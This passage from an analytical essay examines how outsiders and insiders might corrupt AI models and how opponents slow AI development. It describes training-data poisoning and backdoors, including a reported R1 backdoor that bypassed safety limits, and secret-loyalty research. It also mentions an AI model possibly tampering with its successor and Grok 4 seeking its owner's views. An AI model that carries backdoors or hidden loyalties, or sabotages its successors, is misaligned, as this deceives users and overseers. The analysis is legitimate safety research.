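Banerjee and Aarne's main real-world case is DeepSeek's R1 model. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1 by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The backdoor let users bypass the model's safety limits. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, and outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training data to confirm it. If the account is accurate, one person without inside access weakened the limits on a major model, but only for people who knew the trick. That is much less than making the model serve different values for everyone.

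Other cases of "poisoning" probably don't involve training. The security expert Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Developers don't retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching the web. A search company can fix that by ignoring the page, which is much easier than removing something a model has learnt.

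AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a prank that probably has the same explanation. Reddit's r/poison group, which started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

The Pravda network is a more serious attempt. It consists of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year in dozens of languages but attract few human readers, so researchers suspect that the intended audience is AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. That August, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found false claims in only about 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets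 had hardly covered.

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions the studies asked. NewsGuard asked about falsehoods it already knew the network had spread, which can show whether chatbots could be fooled but is a poor measure of how often they are. Neither study shows that Pravda changed what a model learned in training. A chatbot may instead find a Pravda page because nobody else has written about the subject.

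Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would reach a model's training data by simulating an outsider who adds text to public web pages and tracking that text through one public set of filters. About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so placing 250 documents would mean trying about 190,000 pages. They think an automated campaign could do this. A state certainly could, but a few volunteers working by hand could not. Their results also suggest that a propagandist would gain little once the developer had finished post-training.

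### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the most organised attempt by private citizens to corrupt AI models, began around the start of 2026. It supplies website owners with text and code containing deliberate mistakes, in the hope that AI companies will collect and train on it. On the project's website, quoted by Futurism, its founders cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a milder aim of drawing attention to the weaknesses of AI models.

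A source within the project told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The source has an interest in making this claim. If it is true, these insiders have chosen a method that any outsider could use, perhaps because they would be much more likely to go to prison for corrupting their employers' models directly.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, made the first measurements of what Poison Fountain has achieved. They checked 322 samples of its output by hand and found errors in 68%. Public filters of the kind developers use to clean training data did not reliably remove this output, and they let the faulty code through about as often as genuine code. The researchers also found 14 Poison Fountain documents that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, had stored between January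 and June 2026. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so the full number may be higher.

Those 14 documents don't count towards the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study, because those all taught the same link between one cue and one response. Poison Fountain's output contains thousands of unrelated mistakes, each of which competes with a great deal of correct code on the same subject. Such mistakes would probably have to make up a substantial share of a model's training data to make it noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so they can't say what it would do.

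Output from Nepenthes, an older project that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, did reach a public training set. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 collections contained 36 Nepenthes pages in total. Zhang and colleagues searched the 443 million documents that the training set, FineWeb, had taken from those collections and found one Nepenthes page.

Few people are involved in any of this. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 anti-AI actions in posts from 25 Reddit communities, and only 4.6% involved poisoning data. Many more involved altering images to make them harder for AI companies to train on, which artists do to protect their own work. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its forum. After adjusting for how much each person posted, the researchers found that people who posted about taking action were less likely to post abuse than others in the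 same community. An AI company that looked for saboteurs among its most abusive critics would therefore mostly investigate the wrong people.

Poison Fountain's founders seem to want AI to be worse or to arrive later, and nothing suggests that they want it to be misaligned. But data meant to damage a model's abilities may also misalign it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as whether AI should rule over humans. A few bugs scattered through pretraining data are unlikely to have the same effect as this concentrated fine-tuning, but the people behind Poison Fountain cannot check what models learn from their documents.

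### What insiders have done

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for deliberately interfering with the training of models in a research project. When the story came out that October, rumours spread that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and its large language models were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how his team shared out computing resources. ByteDance didn't explain in its public statement how it traced the interference to him.

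If the company's account is right, a junior employee with a grievance wasted his colleagues' work, possibly for weeks, but did not alter a product. He also doesn't seem to have acted on behalf of a group whose values the company had left out.

The two unauthorised changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were political. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had got around its review process and changed Grok's instructions in the early morning. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its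 reviews and have staff monitor the answers at all hours.

Both cases show that someone can redirect a widely used chatbot without permission. But both changes were to the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, not to what Grok had learned, so xAI could undo them quickly. Both were also so crude that the public noticed, which fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that a general political bias is easy to find.

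Known cases are a biased sample because a successful secret change would not be among them. An insider who made a subtler change during post-training might go unnoticed for much longer. Banerjee and Aarne think security inside AI companies, checks on data and tests for hidden behaviour are all underdeveloped. They also note that US courts have apparently not yet decided whether computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them, so the legal deterrent may be weaker than it appears.

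Their list of attackers includes AI systems. Companies increasingly use AI to build new models, and a misaligned model doing that work could tamper with its successor. Security designed only for human insiders would miss this threat.

### Executives and secret loyalties

Executives are often in charge of the controls that most other insiders have to get past. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders may be able to override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that would expose them. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as examples of what powerful people in companies can get away with for years. They fear an executive could be especially tempted if AI abilities suddenly jumped, since a model that secretly served one person might then give that person a great deal of power. Junior engineers have more direct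 access to training but less authority to stop others from asking questions.

An executive is also an unusual saboteur, because an aligned AI is supposed to follow its makers' intentions and the executive is one of those makers. A chief executive who openly gives a model conservative or progressive values is choosing its values, not sabotaging it, however much others object. The executive commits sabotage by secretly making the model serve ends that the company's board, staff and users haven't agreed to. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, defines a model as having a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this.

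Forethought describes such loyalties on two scales. One runs from a model that responds only to a fixed cue to one that constantly assesses whether to act. The other runs from a single fixed action to any action the model predicts will help. The backdoors in the experiments above are at the simple end of both scales. A model at the other end of both would be much more useful to an executive, but whether anyone can build one is still an open research question.

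*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should start work on defences now. It says people can already train basic secret loyalties into publicly available models, and auditors who can only question a model and read its answers fail to detect them. It also reports that a deployed frontier model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

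That description fits Grok 4, which users caught searching for Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company, and so searched for Musk's or xAI's views. If so, nobody intended the behaviour, and it was not a secret loyalty by Forethought's definition. It was also visible, because Grok showed users its searches. The case suggests that a model can come to favour its owner without anyone planting a backdoor, and that outsiders may struggle to tell whether such behaviour is accidental or deliberate.

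A disloyal executive is mostly another danger to people whose values an AI leaves out. An executive who already helps choose the AI's values has little need to threaten anybody, and may leave out the values of the rest of the company too. Outside evaluators could help, but OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators let the company limit whom some of them talk to, and the disloyal executive might be the person who sets those limits.

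### Why hidden damage makes a poor threat

Suppose an AI leaves out a group's values, and the group says it has corrupted the developer's model and will reveal how only if it gets a say in the AI's values. This threat is in one respect stronger than most, because the group has already done the damage and now only has to keep quiet. It doesn't have to convince the developer that it would later do something that would also hurt itself.

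The developer has little reason to believe it, however, because anyone can make the same claim. Suppose that twenty groups make it and one is telling the truth. Suppose also that the real attack has a 30% chance of surviving post-training and, if it survives, a 50% chance of escaping a thorough search. Each threat then has a 0.75% chance (5% × 30% × 50%) of referring to damage that works. A developer that gave every group a share of influence would be giving it to nineteen groups whose claims were false.

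A group demanding money from a developer could prove it had planted a backdoor by demonstrating it, but that would also help the developer remove it. The group might then say it had planted others. The demonstration would make this more worrying, but the developer still couldn't tell how many there were, or whether paying would get it a complete list. It might reasonably prefer to spend the money on retraining.

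A group loses little by letting a chatbot talk nonsense, so a threat to do so is credible, but it also gains the group little. In Nash's bargaining model, a believed threat that lowers the developer's fallback by 0.02 and does the group no harm gains the group only 0.01 in influence. A threat to leave a powerful system misaligned could gain far more, but a group with an enmity below 1 would be worse off if the system stayed misaligned, so it would do better to reveal the damage without getting anything in return.

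Insiders could threaten more serious damage, but they would struggle to make the threat without losing their access. An employee who made it in person would be removed the same day. An anonymous threat would prompt a search among the fairly few people able to carry it out. Most excluded groups also have no insider to call on. A religious movement with no sympathisers on a company's technical staff, for example, can't threaten its post-training data.

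Secret corruption is therefore more plausible as an act than as a bargaining tool. It depends on secrecy, which someone who wants to change an AI's values without asking can maintain. The best evidence so far suggests that an outsider could shift a small model by a few percentage points. An insider could gain much more, but nobody has measured the chance of going undetected.

Employees who object to what their company is doing can put pressure on it better by speaking publicly than by sabotaging a model. In the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026, employees called for controls on the pace of AI development without threatening to damage anything. Such a public statement still shows a company how many of its staff are unhappy, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. If they did threaten to resign, the company could easily believe them, because they could probably find new jobs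 within weeks and would not have to risk an AI disaster.

The statement's effect is unclear. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development two months later, but they had other reasons to, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Open dissent also gives influence to a narrow group, the people AI companies want to employ, and they are not the people an AI's values are most likely to leave out.

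## Political opponents who block or redirect AI

People with no access to a training run can still affect it through the government decisions that AI companies depend on. A developer needs land, electricity, water and building permits, and elected officials or their appointees control access to much of this. Legislatures set the safety rules that developers must follow. Governments also buy a lot of software, and can refuse to buy a model whose behaviour they dislike.

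Officials and voters can use their powers to slow AI down, weaken the rules that make it safer, or change the values a model follows. Refusing a building permit for a data centre does not change a model's values, so it does not directly help an excluded group that wants its own values in an AI. The group might still use the threat of further refusals to bargain.

### How much opponents of data centres have stopped

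Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counted at least 142 activist groups opposing data centers in 24 US states by early 2025 in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) report gives 396 groups at the end of 2025 and 833 groups in 49 states by the end of March 2026. The groups usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space, and hardly any of their complaints concern the values an AI should have.

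Several organisations try to measure what these groups achieve. Data Center Watch counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and its second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations. The firm Relae also counts only cancellations, but its figures, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), are much lower.

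| Quarter of 2026 | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Heatmap News | Cancelled | Not stated | $130 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

A delay costs a developer much less than a cancellation, but the totals for the first half of the year combine the two. Data Center Watch's first report separated them and found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones over two years, so opponents had stopped only 28% of the investment they affected. That share has probably risen since, as Heatmap News finds that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation.

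Heatmap's and Relae's figures for the same three months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its own total is too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. Relae attributes seven of its 16 cancellations to formal denials by local governments, four to zoning bans and five to developers who withdrew. Developers who withdrew may also have run short of money or customers, so both counts could overstate the opponents' effect.

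These losses have not yet stopped the building boom. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) uses satellite images to record when work on each building begins. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second but 55% more than a year earlier. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW. Developers started 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, nearly four times the $260 billion of cancellations that Heatmap counted through September.

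### The pause in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he told regulators to audit every data centre applying to join the main Texas grid, and to connect no new ones until the audit was finished. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large customers had requested 474 GW from the grid, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

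Abbott's order covered much less than those figures suggest. It exempted data centres that generate their own power and those in parts of Texas on other grids, such as El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). About 300 large data centres might face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Many of the remaining requests are speculative, and National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* suggests that well-funded developers may benefit if the audit removes weaker projects from the queue. But it also notes that the pause has no end date and that nobody has published the standard a project must meet.

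In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulators to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete. Gas plants need air permits, so the order partly closed the loophole for sites with their own power. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed the order as an "election year pause", according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). She beat him in November by 57% to 41%.

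Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new data centres until Texas passes laws to protect its residents. She doesn't need a new law to keep permits frozen, since Abbott has already frozen them, according to an investment adviser quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. But she would need the legislature to pass the protections, and Republicans still control the state senate, so the pause could last longer than either party intended.

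### What the midterm elections added

Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* lists nine states where the current or incoming governor has ordered or pledged a pause. These states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity, including everything OpenAI plans to build. Most of the newly elected governors want to pause building only until new rules are ready. In Ohio, for example, Amy Acton wants data centres to use union labour, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy. The 57 GW already under construction is less at risk.

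Voters also restricted data centres directly. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* cites an analysis by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, which found that restrictions passed in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts. Cleanview estimates that the local votes directly affected at least 1.6 to 1.9 GW, a small amount by national standards, though this counts only projects with a reported size. The votes may have a larger effect by frightening officials elsewhere. In Piqua, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters backed a measure aimed at Meta's planned 1.4 GW campus, and they removed the mayor and two other commissioners from office.

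In the AP's poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, but only a quarter called AI data centres crucial to their vote for Congress. Before the election, *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) also found little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections. It can still change what candidates promise. David Crowley, now governor-elect of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium but came out in favour of one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

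The federal government is less likely to act. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Trump can veto their bills, and The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) reports that analysts expect gridlock.

Lost gigawatts are difficult to convert into months of AI progress. If a developer's computing power would normally double every year, and political opposition leaves it with a fifth less than it planned, it falls about four months behind schedule. That is a substantial delay, longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next training run. But the developer could protect its training runs by serving fewer users, or build elsewhere. Candidates who wanted moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia the same week.

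### Weakening the rules that support safety

Most opponents of data centres want governments to control AI companies more tightly. The main effort to loosen AI rules comes from within the industry. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund wants one set of federal rules to replace separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta created its own political funds. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

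AI companies argue for federal rules by saying that fifty different sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and would help China catch up. This isn't an argument for misaligned AI, and some state laws may add paperwork without improving safety. But if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, developers would have fewer obligations than before.

Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows why a company might lobby against a safety rule that protects it, even if every company fears disaster. In the earlier example of two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, who know nothing about capabilities, the risk of disaster is 50% and the race is worth 0.25 to each. If a law requires a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk falls to 20% and the race is worth 0.4 to each. Both teams are better off, yet each would gain by getting an exemption for itself. A company may be particularly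 likely to lobby if it doubts that its competitors will obey.

Existing AI laws fall well short of setting a minimum level of safety. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315. These laws give outsiders information they could use to catch a careless developer, but they don't stop developers from racing each other.

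Efforts to block such laws have had mixed results. Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it, though he gave his own reasons. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump sought a similar result by executive order, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends largely on judges and on how much each state wants the money.

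The industry therefore seems well able to block a particular bill, but safety laws have still passed. Its spending is also less overwhelming than it looks. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $380 million in 2026 on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to figures the Associated Press cites, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one.

### Using government contracts to change a model's values

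Many American conservatives believe that AI companies have left out their values. In July 2025 Trump responded with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, is that models should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

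Supporters of the order can argue that a government may choose what it buys, and that nobody should pay for a model that distorts history. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and other historical figures in its pictures. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to other customers, and companies can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions.

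Critics reply that the order takes a side despite its stated neutrality, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out of models. Training a separate model for the government would also be expensive, so a company might instead change the version everyone uses. Outsiders can't easily tell how far any company has done this. Changing a model's instructions or filing paperwork is much cheaper than retraining, though, and may be enough to satisfy an agency.

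The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a more direct test. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command already restrict what soldiers do, and that a private supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Officials also said they had no plans to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic ruled out. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that AI can combine scattered personal data into surveillance on a scale that existing law wasn't written to address.

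Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That label could keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said the deal included similar limits.

Anthropic sued the government in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. These preliminary rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to sell to other agencies.

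The contract alone gave the Pentagon little bargaining power. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February, so losing even the full $200 million in a single year would have reduced it by only about 1.4%. The supply-chain label threatened far more revenue, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the military. Anthropic still kept its limits, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. This suggests that a large customer may find it easier to choose among AIs with different limits than to force a developer to change its AI. If only one developer had a model good enough for the job, both sides would have more to lose by ending the deal.

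If a president redirects AI by government order, the change may also be short-lived. The next president could define neutrality differently and use the same contracts to push models the other way.

### Why these threats are easy to believe

A threat to sabotage an AI's alignment is hard to believe because the saboteur would usually suffer too. Someone who votes against a data centre risks much less. Suppose AI is worth $5,000 a year to each household in a town, and blocking one campus delays AI everywhere by a day. Each household loses about $14. If the campus would have added $2 a month to each household's electricity bill, blocking it saves each one $24 in the first year, so even households that like AI gain more than they lose. The town also gives up tax revenue, which may be large, but many voters evidently think blocking the campus is worth that loss.

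If a hundred towns reason the same way, AI arrives a hundred days later and each household loses about $1,370. No town can prevent this by approving its own campus. Opposition can therefore slow AI a lot even if few people want it to.

Lawful opponents also have better ways of binding themselves than a secret saboteur does. Schelling's house buyer made a bet that would punish him for paying too much. A politician who publicly promises a moratorium similarly risks losing votes by breaking the promise, and the developer can see that. A referendum can bind more tightly, since officials may be unable to trade away its result. Data Center Watch reports that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium in August that runs until 2031, although nobody had proposed a specific project there.

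Opponents can also survive carrying out a threat and use the reputation they gain the next time they make one. Every official who loses a job over a data centre makes the next town's warning more believable. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked for clear rules for the industry. The company had a reason to look accommodating, though the timing doesn't prove that the elections caused the announcement.

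These threats are limited mainly by what opponents are able to do. A town can refuse a data center and a state can delay many of them, but neither can decide what a developer trains on the chips it already has.

### Whether delay helps alignment

Delay gives researchers more time to learn how to align powerful systems, but it might also bring a rival closer. A slowdown that affects every American developer equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged but shortens their lead over China, where American permits have no effect.

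The race model gives a rough idea of when that becomes dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, each rival limits the leader's safety to the leader's margin over that rival divided by the enmity between them. Suppose the nearest American competitor is three months behind and the enmity is 0.5, while a Chinese developer is nine months behind and the enmity is 1. The limits are then 6 months and 9 months. The leader's safety can't exceed the lower limit, so at first only the American competitor constrains it.

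With these invented numbers, delaying all American developers by up to three months gives researchers time without making the race worse, because the limit from China stays at 6 or more. Longer delays start to make it worse. A five-month delay lowers that limit to 4, so the leader gives up a third of its safety. The longest safe delay would be shorter if the Chinese developer were closer or the hostility greater.

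In practice, delays won't affect all AI developers equally. A pause that mainly affects the runner-up widens the leader's margin and lets the leader be more careful, while one that mainly affects the leader does the opposite. Voters trying to protect their water supply aren't choosing which of these happens.

Blocking data centres is also a poorly timed way to slow AI. Amodei's proposed wait would come when a new model is ready to help build the next one, whereas blocking a data centre delays computing power that would not have arrived for a year or more. According to Cleanview, a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago. If dangerous systems arrive sooner than that, most of the campuses that voters blocked in 2026 would have opened too late to matter. A company short of chips may also cut alignment experiments before it cuts the training of its next product.

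Delay is most likely to help if it comes with rules about how developers use the time. Laws on testing and incident reports could provide some of those rules. A pause over electricity bills can end as soon as the company agrees to pay for its own power, even if nobody has learned how to make its models safer.

### Withholding consent

There is a strong case that people who block a data centre are only declining to give permission, since a company that asks for a permit can be refused. Before Abbott's pause, Texas regulators had asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs. Elsewhere, developers have asked local officials to sign agreements not to disclose details of a project. When a company withholds information about a project, people have a good reason to refuse consent, even if they would have agreed to it on fair terms.

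According to Data Center Watch, Trump has called opposition to data centres a "China PR thing", which experts told PolitiFact was an exaggeration. If officials treated the opponents as foreign saboteurs, they would be investigating people for complaining about water. A few opponents have attacked officials who back data centres, but the rest work through councils, courts and ballots, where companies can argue their case and sometimes win.

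But a local vote can't settle whether AI should go faster or slower, because most of the people affected don't live there. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help find has no vote in Piqua, and neither does someone abroad who would be safer if American companies slowed down.

A company that spends millions to defeat a sensible safety law is acting lawfully, but it may do more harm to alignment than a town that refuses a campus. Governments, meanwhile, don't always stay within the law when they pressure a developer. If the San Francisco judge's preliminary finding is right, the government went beyond a customer's freedom to buy elsewhere and punished Anthropic for its speech.

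Developers can win over many opponents of data centres by paying for power, saving water and answering questions before they build. These are much smaller concessions than giving a group influence over an AI's values, and they leave fewer allies for anyone whose real objection is to those values.

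## Violence against AI developers and infrastructure

Most people who want to stop or slow AI use votes, lawsuits and protests, but in 2026 a few used guns and fire. Someone shot at the home of a city councillor who supported a data centre, and prosecutors say a man who feared human extinction tried to kill the head of OpenAI. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examined these attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), McCabe found that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but found no deaths or coordinated campaign up to October.

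### The attacks of 2026

In the year's most disruptive attack, arsonists burned power cables in south-west Berlin on 3 January. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, most of them until 7 January. The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), an anarchist network that has sabotaged German infrastructure since 2011, claimed responsibility in a statement condemning the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies, including AI. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but police had not identified the arsonists when Computer Weekly published its report.

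On 6 April, shortly before one in the morning, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district, which he had publicly supported. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation. No arrest was known by late October, according to Exame.

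Four days after the shooting, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt there or at OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, soon afterwards. Prosecutors allege that he threw the firebomb, then hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. They also say he carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

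Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. The state charges, which include attempted murder and attempted arson, carry sentences of 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. His lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis and did not want to hurt anyone, and that prosecutors have overcharged him. On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

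Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a car outside Altman's home. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly), though some accounts treat the shot as a second attack.

Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (2026) describes an attack on Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Police said about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti on the building late on 15 September. One slogan called for burning data centres. The vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building. "Ransack" seems too strong for broken windows and graffiti, and police did not mention any damage to research. They arrested a 25-year-old woman and later released her without conditions. The attack came hours before an AI conference that Mila had helped organise, according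 to The Canadian Press's *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026).

Mila was an odd target if the vandals were worried about dangerous AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control.

Other attacks have been minor. People had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's AI-equipped number-plate cameras in the United States by early September, according to Exame. In Amsterdam, Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons filled with a corrosive mixture onto a data centre construction site. The developer said the attack had not affected the foundations or the schedule (24 Kanal's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*).

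### What turns opposition into violence

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, the first academic book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes three kinds of grievance. Material grievances concern jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern a loss of meaning, identity or control over one's life. Existential grievances concern technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilisation. He finds these grievances mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.

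In *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) extends Lubrano's work to AI and expects violence to spread beyond those three movements. He describes grievances about the economy, the power of governments and institutions, and personal and social life, and argues that an "accountability gap" connects them. For example, when an algorithm denies somebody a benefit, its designers may never have heard of the claimant, and no official may have made the decision. Angry people then look for someone or something visible to blame, such as a chief executive or a data centre.

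He adds that AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, so people who see no lawful way to get help may turn to unlawful ones. McCabe's study gives a similar warning, according to Exame, and cites the African National Congress, which formed an armed wing in 1961 after South African police fired on protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation.

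The accountability gap fits the two April attacks less well than Veilleux-Lepage's article suggests. Gibson had openly backed a particular building, and Altman runs a company that says it is trying to build superintelligence, so an attacker would not have needed to look for someone to blame. The gap may matter more in future cases, for instance if a family loses someone because of an automated medical decision.

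Veilleux-Lepage also acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over them. He answers that grievances are necessary for this violence but far from sufficient. That is plausible, but it means his theory can't predict how many attacks there will be, and he doesn't claim it can.

Lawful channels are also more open to some opponents than to others. People who object to a local data centre can often vote against it, as many Americans did in November 2026. But someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within a few years needs several governments to act quickly, and is therefore more likely to conclude that lawful politics has failed, even in a healthy democracy.

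### How protecting one target can endanger another

Veilleux-Lepage warns that if companies guard their headquarters and their executives' homes, attackers may choose people and places with less protection. He calls this substitution, and others call it target displacement. The danger could move from executives to researchers on open university campuses, and from company offices to the electrical substations that supply them. Local officials are particularly exposed because they have little security and their neighbours know where they live.

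Security is still useful even when some attackers move to other targets. If guards at one site turn away ten attackers and four go elsewhere, the guards have still prevented six attacks. But those four may now threaten people who cannot afford guards, such as a councillor on a modest salary.

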